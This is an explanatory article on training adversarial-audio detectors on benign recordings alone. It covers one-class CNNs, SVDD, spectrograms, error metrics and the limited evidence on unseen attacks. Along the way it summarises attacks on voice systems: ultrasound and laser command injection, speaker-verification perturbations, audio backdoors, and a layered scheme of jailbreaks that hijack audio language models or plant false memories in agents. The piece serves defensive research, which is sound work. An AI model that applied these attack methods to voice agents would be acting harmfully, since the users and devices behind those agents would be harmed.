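# Detecting adversarial audio when attack examples are scarce: one-class CNNs and variational autoencoders compared

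## Adversarial audio and how detection is measured

Adversarial audio is sound that an attacker has altered, or injected into a microphone, so that a machine-learning system gives the output the attacker wants. A voice assistant may carry out a command that nobody in the room heard, or a bank's telephone line may accept a stranger as the account holder. A detector examines the recording before the system acts on it. Engineers would normally train a detector on many examples of both attacks and benign (attack-free) audio. Defenders rarely have enough attack recordings for that, so some detectors learn from benign audio alone. A one-class convolutional neural network (CNN) draws a boundary around the features of benign recordings. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress and rebuild benign recordings, and it flags any recording it rebuilds badly. Both methods reduce a recording to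 a single number, and interpreting that number requires some knowledge of speech systems, the marks that attacks leave in sound, and how researchers count errors.

### Speech systems and spectrograms

Speech recognition turns speech into text, while speaker verification decides whether a voice belongs to the claimed speaker. *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains that a recogniser evens out the differences between speakers to extract the words, whereas a speaker system averages out the words to isolate the voice.

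A verifier works in two stages (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems*). At enrolment the user speaks a few samples, and a neural network turns them into an embedding, a list of numbers that the system stores. Later the network computes an embedding for a new recording, and the system compares it with the stored one. In *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025) write the similarity as f(x_e, x_v), where x_e is the enrolled sample and x_v is the new one. The verifier accepts the speaker if the similarity reaches a preset value τ. An impersonation attack succeeds when it raises the similarity for a stranger's recording from below τ to τ or above.

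Both kinds of system start from a waveform. A microphone converts air pressure into a voltage, and a converter measures that voltage thousands of times a second. Capturing a frequency requires a sampling rate at least twice as high, so a recording at 16,000 samples a second, a common rate for speech, holds nothing above 8 kHz.

A waveform shows how loud a sound is at each instant, but not which frequencies make it up. A spectrogram shows both. To make one, the computer cuts the waveform into short overlapping windows, calculates how much energy each window has at each frequency (a Fourier transform), and lines up the results in a grid, with time running across and frequency running up. *MicGuard* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a detector of injected commands, uses windows of 512 samples that overlap by 375, so each window begins 137 samples after the last. At 16,000 samples a second, a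 window covers 32 milliseconds, and one second of speech becomes a grid of 257 frequency rows by 114 time columns. A vowel appears on the grid as a stack of bands, an "s" as a smear near the top, and a steady whistle as a single horizontal line. Networks designed for images can process the grid because it has the form of a picture.

### Hostile audio and its traces

An adversarial perturbation is a faint signal δ that an attacker adds to a recording x of ordinary speech. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks*, require that the model's output for x + δ differ from its output for x, and that the size of δ stay under a bound ε so that people cannot tell the two recordings apart. Wang, Lei and colleagues set the bound at 0.01 on a waveform that runs from −1 to 1, so no sample changed by more than 1% of the maximum amplitude.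 In their experiments, the attack succeeded every time when the attacker had full access to the verifier and fed it the file digitally.

An adversarial perturbation leaves a weak, noise-like residue on top of the speech. The residue is hard to isolate because it overlaps legitimate speech in frequency. *MetaGuardian* (2025), which proposes a physical filter for voice assistants, notes that protecting against it can therefore impair the recognition of real commands. Some attackers also use a model of human hearing to hide the residue where listeners are least likely to notice it, and its form varies with the target model and the attack algorithm. Playing the file through a loudspeaker may weaken the residue. Wang, Lei and colleagues found that playback and re-recording cut the attack success rate from 100% to an average of 33.5% against RawNet, a verifier that works directly on waveforms,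 but left it at 100% against another verifier, ECAPA. Playback also adds the loudspeaker's own colouring to the recording, so a detector that flags such a file may be responding almost entirely to the loudspeaker rather than the perturbation.

Injection attacks send a spoken command to the microphone on ultrasound, a laser beam or electromagnetic waves. The microphone's parts turn it into a signal that looks like ordinary recorded speech, though people nearby hear nothing. Liu, Lin and colleagues looked for traces common to all three methods and found two candidates.

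One sign of an attack is a leftover of the carrier, the steady high-frequency wave that transports the command. A converter running at 48,000 samples a second cannot represent a 32 kHz tone, so the tone appears at |32 − 48| = 16 kHz, as a straight line across the whole spectrogram. The line is easy to spot but unreliable, because many microphones filter out the carrier before sampling, and electromagnetic injection and lasers whose brightness follows the audio directly don't produce the line.

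The other trace is disorder in the spectrum, which arises because the microphone's circuits distort signals they were not built to receive. The researchers measured this disorder with sample entropy, a number that rises as a signal becomes less regular. It averaged about 0.08 for ordinary recordings and between 0.36 and 0.61 for the three kinds of injection. This wide gap suggests that injection should be easier to detect than a well-made perturbation. Laser injection may leave further signs, as an initial investigation in *Protecting Voice-Controlled Devices against LASER Injection Attacks* (2023) found extra noise at low and middle frequencies and none of the echo and reverberation that real sound picks up in a room.

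Spoofing is the imitation of a particular person's voice, either by replaying a recording of that person or by generating speech with a computer. Unlike adversarial audio, it does not have to exploit a quirk of the model, because the voice really does resemble the victim's and may fool people too. Kamel and colleagues list the traces of replay as playback and re-recording artefacts, a lack of natural variation, and mismatched room acoustics. Synthetic speech contains imperfections left by its generator, and these shrink as generators improve. An attacker can also combine spoofing with adversarial audio by adding a perturbation to synthetic speech to get past both the verifier and a spoofing detector.

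The newest targets are audio language models, large language models that accept sound as input. According to *Voice Agents (2026)*, researchers first forced speech-to-text systems to produce chosen transcripts, then made the perturbations imperceptible to humans, and have since used such perturbations to hijack audio language models. The possible harm has also grown. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that keep memories between conversations and operate software, household devices or robots. A hostile recording can plant a false memory in such an agent or trigger a physical action.

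Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, sort attempts to make these models produce unsafe answers by the point at which the attacker intervenes:

- At the signal layer the attacker changes the waveform, by a perturbation or by ordinary processing such as added reverberation, compression or a change of speed.
- At the acoustic layer the words keep their meaning while the accent, emotion or apparent age of the speaker changes. The trace is an unusual voice, which plenty of harmless recordings also have.
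- At the embedding layer the attacker works on the model's internal representation of speech. Some of these attacks come back out as synthesised audio.
- At the semantic layer the attacker changes only what is said. A voice reads out a harmful request plainly, wraps it in a story, or buries it among innocent questions.

A semantic attack does not have to leave an acoustic trace, because a person can speak the request in a normal voice into a normal microphone. Only the meaning of the request then separates it from benign audio. Unwanted commands in plain speech predate audio language models. *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio* (Liu, Kapadia and Williamson, 2023) describes a 2017 Burger King commercial in which a spoken question activated Google Home speakers in viewers' homes.

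### Scores, thresholds and errors

A detector gives each recording an anomaly score. The higher the score, the less the recording resembles the benign audio the detector learned from. The defender picks a threshold, and the detector flags every recording whose score lies above it. (This threshold has nothing to do with τ, the similarity at which a speaker verifier accepts a voice.)

Suppose a detector gives ten benign recordings and five attacks these invented scores:

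- Benign: 8, 11, 13, 16, 19, 22, 24, 29, 36, 47
- Attack: 26, 33, 41, 52, 68

The false-alarm rate is the share of benign recordings that the detector flags, and the miss rate is the share of attacks that it accepts. With the threshold at 30, two of the ten benign recordings (36 and 47) lie above it, so the false-alarm rate is 20%. One of the five attacks (26) lies below it, so the miss rate is also 20%. Raising the threshold can reduce false alarms but increase misses, and lowering it can do the reverse.

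| Threshold | Benign recordings flagged | False-alarm rate | Attacks accepted | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3 of 10 | 30% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 30 | 2 of 10 | 20% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 40 | 1 of 10 | 10% | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| 50 | 0 of 10 | 0% | 3 of 5 | 60% |

The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the false-alarm rate equals the miss rate, here 20%. On real data the two are seldom exactly equal, so researchers use the nearest point or interpolate. The EER makes detectors easy to compare, but finding that threshold requires attack recordings. A defender who has only benign audio can still set the false-alarm rate. For a rate of one in ten, for example, the threshold can be anywhere between 36 and 47, such as 40. The defender can't measure the corresponding miss rate, 40% in this example, without attack recordings.

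The AUC, short for area under the curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign recording, with ties counted as half. It doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. The example has 5 × 10 = 50 pairs of an attack and a benign recording. The attack scoring 26 scores higher than seven benign recordings, the one at 33 higher than eight, the one at 41 higher than nine, and the attacks at 52 and 68 higher than all ten. The attack therefore scores higher in 7 + 8 + 9 + 10 + 10 = 44 of the 50 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.88. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Even with an AUC of 0.88, this detector misses three of the five attacks if the threshold is set to avoid any false alarms on these recordings.

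None of these measures depends on how common attacks are, although their frequency matters a great deal in use. In the example, a third of the recordings are attacks. If a device instead received 10,000 recordings, of which ten were attacks, a detector with both error rates at 20% would catch eight attacks and raise 1,998 false alarms.

### One error, several names

Papers on audio security do not agree on what to call the two errors, and the abbreviations can mislead. Much of the field comes from biometrics, where the "positive" result is that the system lets someone in. Liu, Lin and colleagues follow that habit: an attack that MicGuard accepts is a false positive, and a benign recording that it refuses is a false rejection. Wang, Lei and colleagues, whose one-class detector bears the name CODA-OCC, use "FAR" for the share of benign audio flagged and "FRR" for the share of attacks missed.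 In biometrics FAR usually stands for false acceptance rate, which would be the opposite error. With the threshold of the example at 25, the two conventions give this:

| Error | Name in Liu, Lin and colleagues | Name in Wang, Lei and colleagues | Value at threshold 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | FRR | FAR | 30% |
| Miss rate | FPR | FRR | 0% |

The same detector at the same setting would thus have an "FRR" of 30% in one paper and 0% in the other. From here on, every such figure appears as a false-alarm rate or a miss rate, whatever its name in the source. The EER and the AUC need no conversion because swapping the names of the two errors doesn't change either value.

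The abbreviation "ASR" is also ambiguous. It stands for automatic speech recognition in some papers and for attack success rate in others, including the survey by Feng and colleagues. An attack success rate is the share of attacks that get the output the attacker wanted from the target system. It cannot be used as a miss rate, because a detector may accept an attack recording that then fails to fool the recogniser or verifier behind it.

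## Why train a detector on benign audio alone

A defender who holds a million benign recordings and ten attacks could still train a two-class detector on them. The case for leaving the attacks out rests on five claims:

1. Attack recordings are few.
2. The attacks a defender holds do not represent the ones that will come later.
3. A two-class model fits the attacks it has seen and does badly on others.
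4. Benign audio is plentiful, and regular enough to model.
5. An attack looks unusual beside benign audio.

Zhang, Jiang and Duan (2020) argued much of this case for spoofed speech in *One-class Learning Towards Synthetic Voice Spoofing Detection*. Two-class training assumes that each class will look much the same in use as in training. They thought this reasonable for genuine speech, given enough speakers, but hardly true of fakes, because speech synthesis keeps changing. *STEP* (2026) applies the same reasoning to audio backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model during its training. Its detector is built from benign samples alone, so that it doesn't depend on knowing what the trigger sounds like.

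### How scarce attacks are

In *DolphinAttack*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) used ultrasound to send spoken commands to phones and smart speakers, and built a small detector for the attack. They used two speech synthesisers to say "Hey Siri" in 12 voices, and kept two recordings of each voice, one from ordinary playback and one that a microphone had recovered from ultrasound. They computed 15 features from each of the 24 recordings. They then trained a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest gap between two classes, on five recordings of each kind. It classified the other 14 recordings correctly, seven of each kind.

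Detecting seven out of seven attacks is weak evidence. A detector that catches 59% of attacks in the long run would still catch seven in a row about 2.5% of the time, which is the cut-off for a two-sided 95% exact interval, so the result is compatible with any true detection rate from 59% to 100%. Raising the lower end to 95% would take 72 attacks without a miss, and raising it to 99% would take 368. The calculation also assumes that the test attacks are independent samples of what a device will face, but all seven contained the same two words from the same two synthesisers. The team claimed only that detection was feasible, and that is about all the test supports.

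Perturbations are less scarce because a computer generates them. In *Adversarial Example Detection by Classification for Deep Speech Recognition*, Samizade, Tan and colleagues (2019) needed about 40 seconds to attack a one-second recording with a black-box attack, which uses only the recogniser's inputs and outputs, and about four minutes with a white-box attack, which uses its internal workings. At 40 seconds each, 1,800 examples take 20 hours. Wang and colleagues produced 629,735 attack recordings, and all but 45,352 of them had passed through a real loudspeaker and phone. Injected commands don't have to be rare in a laboratory either. In *Learning Normality is Enough*, Li, Ji and colleagues tested a detector of inaudible commands on 383,320 samples from 24 smart devices.

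Attack examples are thus scarce for a device maker without such a laboratory, but not for the research field as a whole. The large collections may lack variety, however. Every perturbation in the Wang collection comes from versions of one method, projected gradient descent, which changes the waveform in small steps that each raise the verifier's similarity score. The attacks targeted four verifiers, alone or in groups of three, and the speech came from one corpus of audiobooks. A detector trained on over half a million such recordings could still miss attacks made with a different method.

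### Attacks the detector has not met

Samizade and colleagues tested how well a two-class CNN detects both the kind of attack it was trained on and a kind it wasn't. Their white-box set held 900 attacks on DeepSpeech, a speech-to-text system, and 900 benign recordings from the Common Voice corpus. Their black-box set held 1,800 attacks on a recogniser of single-word commands and 1,800 benign recordings from the Speech Commands corpus. They trained the CNN on three quarters of one set, tested it on either the remaining quarter or the other set, and averaged the results of ten runs. Half the recordings in each set were benign, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

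| Attacks in training | Attacks in the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | White-box | 99.31% |
| White-box | Black-box | 82.07% |
| Black-box | Black-box | 98.42% |
| Black-box | White-box | 48.76% |
| Both | White-box | 95.53% |
| Both | Black-box | 96.41% |

Samizade and colleagues concluded that the two methods leave quite different perturbations and that each needs dedicated training. The experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because the target model, speech corpus and recording lengths changed along with the attack. Speech Commands recordings last about a second, while the white-box set included recordings of up to seven seconds, and the researchers padded every input with zeros to the length of the longest. A network trained on the short commands had therefore seen only padding where the longer recordings have speech. It might have failed on benign Common Voice recordings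 as well, but accuracy alone doesn't separate false alarms from misses, since a detector that flagged everything would also score 50%.

In the same study, the detector handled unseen attacks better when they resembled the ones it was trained on. When the researchers left one length of target sentence out of white-box training and tested on it with the same attack method, accuracy stayed above 99% in all three cases. The detector had more difficulty when the attack method, model and corpus all changed together. Wang and colleagues describe a similar pattern in an earlier two-class detector, which handled new settings of an attack but struggled with new perturbation methods.

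Training on both sets restored most of the lost accuracy, leaving it about four points lower on white-box attacks and two points lower on black-box attacks. *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications* (2022), a survey, holds that two-class detection may be more accurate but requires a classifier for each threat. This result counts somewhat against that requirement, since one network handled two threats. The survey also puts the 2019 detector's accuracy at approximately 100%, which is right only when the training and test attacks match.

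Zhang, Jiang and Duan provide a cleaner comparison from spoofing research. They used the ASVspoof 2019 benchmark, whose training recordings contain six kinds of synthetic or converted speech. Their network, trained with the usual two-class softmax loss, had an EER of 0.35% on further recordings of those six attacks. On an evaluation set with 13 attacks, 11 of them new, the EER rose to 4.69%. Genuine speech had much the same distribution in both sets, so the new attacks probably account for most of the rise. The EER was below 1% on eight of the 13 attacks but 23.48% on one, A17, and a defender cannot know beforehand which new attacks will be that hard to detect.

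There is less evidence of this kind for perturbations. *Representation Learning to Classify and Detect Adversarial Attacks against Speaker and Speech* (2021) treated detecting unknown attacks as a separate task, and Wang and colleagues describe its approach as accurate but hard to generalise to such attacks. They say they train on benign audio to avoid overfitting to known attacks, but their 2025 comparison includes no two-class detector. The 2019 experiment has confounds, but it tests the claim more directly.

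### How regular benign audio is

Benign audio is plentiful, and collecting it requires no attacks. Wang and colleagues trained their plain one-class detector on 120,410 utterances by 500 speakers, all from audiobooks. It is less clear that benign audio is regular. The detector learned what audiobooks sound like, but benign audio includes much else. It flagged 8.0% of benign recordings from other audiobook readers and 65.7% of benign recordings from YouTube, which have background noise and sometimes several speakers.

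If a defender trains on several kinds of benign audio, the benign class may form several clusters with gaps between them. *SAMO* (2022) warns that grouping all genuine speech into one cluster risks accepting unseen spoofing attacks that would otherwise fall between the dense regions of genuine speech. It proposes using multiple centres for genuine speech.

Bagirov, Ivanov and Shpilman (2022), in *Improving State-of-the-Art in One-Class Classification by Leveraging Unlabeled Data*, measured the effect of variety in the normal class on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. They treated vehicles as normal and animals as anomalies. As the normal class grew from one kind of vehicle to four, the AUC of a one-class support vector machine fell from 0.74 to 0.57. The AUC of OC-CNN, a one-class CNN that learns to separate normal features from random noise,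 fell from 0.90 to 0.82. That of CSI, which learns partly by predicting how an image has been transformed, rose slightly, from 0.85 to 0.88. At least with photographs, variety in the normal class is therefore a problem for some one-class methods more than for one-class training in general.

### Using the few attacks at hand

Most defenders have at least a few attack examples, and discarding them can make the detector worse. *Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection with Few Positive Samples* (2022), which concerns industrial sensor readings, notes that models trained on normal data alone tend to raise many false alarms, and that newer methods use a few labelled anomalies to reduce the number.

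OC-Softmax, the loss that Zhang, Jiang and Duan proposed, keeps attacks in the training set but treats the two classes differently. A network turns each recording into an embedding, and training also learns a single direction that stands for genuine speech. The angle θ between the embedding and that direction shows how far the recording is from genuine. For N recordings the loss is

L = (1/N) Σ log(1 + exp(α (m_y − cos θ) (−1)^y))

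where y is 0 for genuine speech and 1 for an attack. The scale α was 20 in their experiments, and the two margins were m_0 = 0.9 for genuine speech and m_1 = 0.2 for attacks. Training pulls genuine speech to within about 26 degrees of the learned direction (the angle whose cosine is 0.9) and pushes attacks more than about 78 degrees away (the angle whose cosine is 0.2).

A genuine recording contributes 0.31 to the sum if cos θ = 0.95 and 4.02 if cos θ = 0.7. An attack contributes 10 if cos θ = 0.7, but less than 0.02 if cos θ is 0 or below. Known attacks can therefore be scattered, as long as they are far from genuine speech. The ordinary softmax loss tends to cluster them around a single direction, and a new kind of attack may not fall near it.

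OC-Softmax had an EER of 2.19% on the 13 evaluation attacks, compared with 4.69% for softmax and 3.26% for AM-Softmax, a two-class loss with the same margin for both classes. AM-Softmax did better than OC-Softmax on seven of the 13 attacks. The largest improvements from OC-Softmax came on A17, where the EER fell from 13.45% to 9.22%, and A18, where it fell from 4.27% to 0.90%. The training set held 22,800 spoofed recordings and only 2,580 genuine ones. OC-Softmax thus helps when the training attacks are unrepresentative, but these results are weak evidence of how it would perform with only a handful of them.

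Deep SAD can use a handful of labelled attacks in training. *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2019) introduced it as an extension of Deep SVDD, which trains a network to place benign inputs near a fixed centre. *From Unsupervised to Semi-supervised Anomaly Detection Methods for HRRP Targets* (2021), which applies it to radar data, gives the loss. Each unlabelled example, which the method assumes is normal, contributes its squared distance from the centre, d². Each labelled anomaly contributes η/d², where η sets the weight of the labelled examples. With η = 1, an attack at d² = 0.1 contributes 10, while one at d² = 10 contributes only 0.1, so training pushes known attacks away from the centre but not towards any particular location. The loss averages these contributions and adds a term that keeps the network's weights small.

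*Deep Random Projection Outlyingness for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2021) reports how much labelled anomalies helped detection on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. In each of ten runs, the labelled anomalies came from two randomly chosen classes.

| Share of labelled anomalies in training | AUC, one normal class | AUC, three normal classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.877 | 0.783 |
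| 1% | 0.881 | 0.835 |
| 10% | 0.904 | 0.845 |

The standard deviations were around 0.05, so the first step in the middle column could easily be noise. The gain with three normal classes is larger, which suggests that a few attacks help most when the benign class is too varied for a single centre to describe well. Speech from many rooms and microphones may be such a case, but an experiment on pictures of clothing can't show whether it is.

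In outlier exposure, the defender trains the detector to give high scores to a sample of examples from outside the benign class, hoping that it will also give high scores to attacks. The examples need not be attacks of the expected kind. Bagirov and colleagues cite several studies in which a small and possibly biased sample of outliers improved one-class classifiers. Audio outliers would need to be chosen carefully. If they all came from a different microphone than the benign audio, for example, the detector could learn to recognise the microphone.

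Positive-unlabelled learning needs no labelled attacks. It uses known benign recordings (the "positive" class in this literature) and unlabelled recordings that presumably include some attacks, such as a log of requests to a voice assistant. Suppose that 90% of 1,000 unlabelled recordings are benign, and that a detector accepts 880 of the 1,000. The detector accepts 95% of known benign recordings, so about 855 of the 880 should be benign. That leaves about 25 accepted attacks out of 100, an estimated miss rate of 25%. Training can then adjust the detector to reduce this estimate.

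The weak point is that the defender has to estimate the benign share. If the true share were 92%, the same counts would give 6 missed attacks out of 80, a miss rate of 7.5%. At 93%, they would give a negative number of missed attacks. The version of the method that Bagirov and colleagues use replaces negative values with zero.

They also tested what happens when the attacks hidden in the unlabelled data differ from those that arrive later. With aeroplanes from CIFAR-10 as the normal class, they compared OC-CNN with a version that also learned from unlabelled images, using one kind of anomaly in training and another in the test:

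| Anomaly among the unlabelled images | Anomaly in the test | AUC, normal images only | AUC, with unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Bird | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Bird | Car | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Car | Ship | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Bird | Cat | 0.80 | 0.92 |

Unlabelled images improved detection in three cases out of four, including one where the training and test anomalies had little in common. In the fourth case, they made detection much worse. The version trained with cars had presumably learned to tell aeroplanes from cars, which helps little in detecting birds, and it lost much of OC-CNN's general ability to recognise images that aren't aeroplanes. Half of the unlabelled images were anomalies, a far higher share than most voice services would see. Bagirov and colleagues found that positive-unlabelled methods can struggle when more than 90% of the unlabelled data is normal. They suggest using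 a statistical test to compare the detector's scores on the known normal data and the unlabelled data. If the test shows no difference, a one-class method is the safer choice.

For audio, a few attack examples should help most when later attacks share their physical cause. Injected commands are a plausible case, since the disorder they leave in the spectrum comes from the microphone's own circuits. The examples mislead a detector when they differ from the benign recordings in some accidental way, such as length, room or device. The DolphinAttack paper reduced that risk by pairing each attack with a benign recording of the same voice and words, which makes its 24 recordings more useful than such a small set would otherwise be. A defender with only a few attacks can easily copy that design.

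### Unusual is not the same as hostile

A detector trained without attack examples still relies on assumptions about attacks. Bagirov and colleagues observe that every one-class method assumes something about the missing class, such as that it is spread evenly, sits where normal examples are rare, or resembles Gaussian noise. How well the method works depends on how closely real attacks match its assumption.

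How much suspicion a recording deserves depends on how common similar recordings are in both attacks and benign audio. Suppose heavy echo occurs in 0.1% of benign recordings and 0.01% of attacks, while a faint hiss occurs in 1% of benign recordings and 50% of attacks. A detector that ranks recordings only by their rarity in benign audio will rank the echo as more suspicious, even though the echo is ten times as common in benign audio as in attacks and the hiss is fifty times as common in attacks as in benign audio. Training on benign audio alone cannot correct this error because benign recordings don't show how common either sound is in attacks.

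Bagirov and colleagues found a severe case of this among Twitter accounts. They trained a one-class support vector machine on genuine users and tested it on several kinds of bots. The AUC was 0.98 for one kind but 0.20 for another, which the dataset calls traditional bots. An AUC of 0.20 means the detector rated a randomly chosen traditional bot as more normal than a randomly chosen genuine user about four times out of five. Reversing the scores would have worked better for these bots, but a defender would have needed some labelled bots to know that.

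The plain one-class detector that Wang and colleagues tested had a milder form of the problem. It flagged 61.9% of the attacks but 65.7% of harmless YouTube recordings. The detector was trained on audiobook speech, and the attacker deliberately stayed close to that by adding only faint perturbations to the same kind of audio, while people uploading videos had no reason to match it.

The assumption is easier to defend if the detector measures something the attack depends on. *STEP* takes this approach with backdoors. It distorts a recording in ways that should preserve its meaning, superimposes other sounds that should destroy that meaning, and measures how stable the target model's output is in each case. The one-class detector then classifies this pattern of responses instead of the sound itself. A hidden trigger has to override the rest of the recording, so there is some reason to expect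 an unusual pattern. There is no such reason with a semantic attack, which only needs the words to be clear.

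## How a one-class CNN draws its boundary

A one-class CNN combines a convolutional network, which turns a recording into a list of numbers called features, with a boundary in the space of those features. Such boundaries come from two methods developed around 2000, the one-class support vector machine (SVM) and support vector data description (SVDD).

### The hyperplane and the hypersphere

Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues (1999), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, set out to find a simple region that a new example from the same source would rarely fall outside. Their one-class SVM uses the origin, the point where every feature is zero, as a stand-in for everything abnormal. It looks for a hyperplane (a flat surface in many dimensions) with the benign examples on one side and the origin as far away as possible on the other. For n recordings x_i with features φ(x_i),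 it solves

minimise ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/νn) Σ ξ_i, subject to ⟨w, φ(x_i)⟩ ≥ ρ − ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0

The vector w sets the orientation of the hyperplane, and ρ/‖w‖ is its distance from the origin. The slack ξ_i allows a benign recording to fall on the wrong side, with a penalty. The anomaly score of a new recording x is ρ − ⟨w, φ(x)⟩, which is positive when φ(x) is on the same side of the hyperplane as the origin.

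SVDD, which Tax and Duin published in 2004, looks for the smallest hypersphere, with centre c and radius R, that holds most of the benign examples:

minimise R² + (1/νn) Σ ξ_i, subject to ‖φ(x_i) − c‖² ≤ R² + ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0

The setting ν limits how many training recordings can end up outside the sphere. Suppose there are 1,000 recordings and ν is 0.05, so νn is 50. Reducing R² by 1 lowers the first term by 1 and adds 1/50 for each recording outside. With 30 recordings outside, this adds 0.6 and the total falls, but with 60 it adds 1.2 and the total rises. The sphere therefore shrinks until about 50 recordings, or 5%, lie on or outside it. This limit applies to the training recordings, and the false-alarm rate on new audio can be higher.

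The one-class SVM and SVDD can classify an extreme input differently. In an example with two features, the SVM's boundary is a hyperplane with w = (0.6, 0.8) and ρ = 2, and SVDD's is a circle with centre (2, 2) and radius 1. Both methods flag a recording at (1, 1). A recording at (10, 10) is 11.3 from the centre of the circle, so SVDD flags it, but the SVM accepts it because ⟨w, φ(x)⟩ is 14, well above ρ.

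The disagreement disappears with a Gaussian kernel, a measure of similarity that gives every example an implicit feature vector of length 1. The squared distance from the centre is then 1 − 2⟨c, φ(x)⟩ + ‖c‖², so an example is closer to c exactly when its product with c is larger. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, note that the two methods are equivalent in this case. They also note that kernel methods usually need good input features designed by hand, and that the computation grows at least with the square of the number of examples. For the 120,410 audiobook utterances that Wang and colleagues used, a full table of similarities would have 14.5 billion entries.

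### Features from a CNN

A CNN slides small filters across the spectrogram. Each filter responds strongly to a particular pattern, such as a horizontal line or a sudden onset, wherever it occurs. Later layers combine these responses into larger patterns, and the last layers usually turn them into a single list of a few hundred or a few thousand features. The network might reduce a second of speech from a grid of 257 by 114 numbers to a list of 512 features.

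According to the survey *One-Class Classification* (Perera, Oza and Patel, 2021), good features for one-class detection are compact and descriptive. Compact features place examples of the benign class close together, and descriptive features place examples of other classes elsewhere. Benign recordings can be used to test whether features are compact, but not whether they are descriptive. For example, a network that gives every recording the same features is perfectly compact but can't distinguish attacks from benign recordings.

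The simplest design uses a network already trained for another task to compute features for the benign recordings, then fits a one-class SVM or SVDD to those features. The features stay fixed, even if they suit attack detection poorly. Adapting them requires a training objective that works without attack examples. *Learning Deep Features for One-Class Classification* (2018) uses an outside dataset with several labelled classes to keep the features descriptive. OC-CNN uses artificial noise instead, and Deep SVDD uses only the distance from a centre.

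### OC-CNN: benign features against noise

Oza and Patel (2019), in *One-Class Convolutional Neural Network*, turned the one-class problem into an ordinary two-class problem by inventing the second class. They worked with images, but the procedure is the same for a spectrogram:

1. Take a pretrained CNN and remove its final classification layer. Oza and Patel used AlexNet and VGG16, two networks that had learned to recognise objects in photographs. They froze the convolutional layers and let training change only the fully connected layers after them.
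2. Pass a batch of K benign inputs through the network to get K feature vectors, and label them 0. Their batch size was 64.
3. Draw K vectors of the same length from N(0, s²I), which means that every entry is independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation s. Label these pseudo-negatives 1. Oza and Patel set s to 0.01.
4. Train a small classifier to tell the two apart. The same training also adjusts the unfrozen layers of the CNN.
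5. At test time, leave out the noise. Pass the new recording through the CNN and the classifier, and use the probability of label 1 as the anomaly score.

The loss is the binary cross-entropy over the 2K vectors in the batch:

L = −(1/2K) Σ [y_j log q_j + (1 − y_j) log(1 − q_j)]

where y_j is the label and q_j is the probability that the classifier gives to noise. With natural logarithms, a benign vector contributes 0.11 to the sum if q is 0.1 and 2.30 if q is 0.9. (The paper defines its probability as that of label 0 but keeps this formula, which would reward wrong answers if a programmer copied it literally.)

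Oza and Patel tested the method on photographs of odd-looking objects, faces from phone cameras and Chinese fonts. These are some of the AUCs with VGG16:

| Method | Abnormal objects | Faces | Fonts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-class SVM, original features | 0.648 | 0.583 | 0.749 |
| Two-class SVM, original features against noise | 0.642 | 0.575 | 0.707 |
| SVDD, original features | 0.803 | 0.642 | 0.889 |
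| OC-CNN | 0.842 | 0.735 | 0.929 |
| One-class SVM, features trained by OC-CNN | 0.846 | 0.723 | 0.942 |

The noise did not help a two-class SVM with fixed features. The benefit seems to come from training the features, because a one-class SVM improved greatly when it used OC-CNN's features. Presumably training strengthens the patterns that benign inputs share, which moves those inputs away from the origin, while inputs without those patterns move less.

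When Bagirov and colleagues re-implemented OC-CNN for the experiments on aeroplanes, cars and birds, they froze the entire feature extractor and trained only the classifier, so their AUCs may understate what the original method can do. But the extractor had already been trained on photographs that included some of the same kinds of object, and they warn against comparing OC-CNN directly with methods that lack this advantage. Perera and colleagues also list OC-CNN among the methods that use data from outside the benign class.

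### The far side of the benign cluster

In many dimensions, Gaussian noise centered on the origin lies near a thin shell, with almost nothing inside. With 512 features and s = 0.1, the squared length of a noise vector is a sum of 512 terms that average 0.01 each, or about 5.12. The shell's radius is therefore about √5.12 = 2.26, and the standard deviation of the vector's length is only 0.07. For VGG16, which has 4,096 features, the radius is 6.4 with s = 0.1 and 0.64 with the published s = 0.01.

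A linear classifier doesn't use the whole shell. It measures how far each vector extends in one direction, and in any single direction nearly all the noise lies within 0.3 of zero when s is 0.1. Suppose that the benign features centre on a point 8 units from the origin, and that training produces a boundary at 4 units along that direction, with q = 1/(1 + exp(t − 4)) for a vector that extends t units along it. A few invented recordings would then get these scores:

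| Recording | Position t | Distance from benign centre | Score q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical benign recording | 8 | 0 | 0.018 |
| Attack nearer the origin | 3 | 5 | 0.731 |
| Attack off to the side | 8 | 6 | 0.018 |
| Attack beyond the benign centre | 12 | 4 | 0.0003 |

The detector catches only the attack nearer the origin. It can't distinguish the attack off to the side from a typical benign recording, and it scores the attack on the far side as more benign than benign speech. SVDD with a radius of 3 would flag all three. A classifier with non-linear layers could in principle curve its boundary around the benign cluster, but training doesn't push it to do so because no pseudo-negatives lie on the far side.

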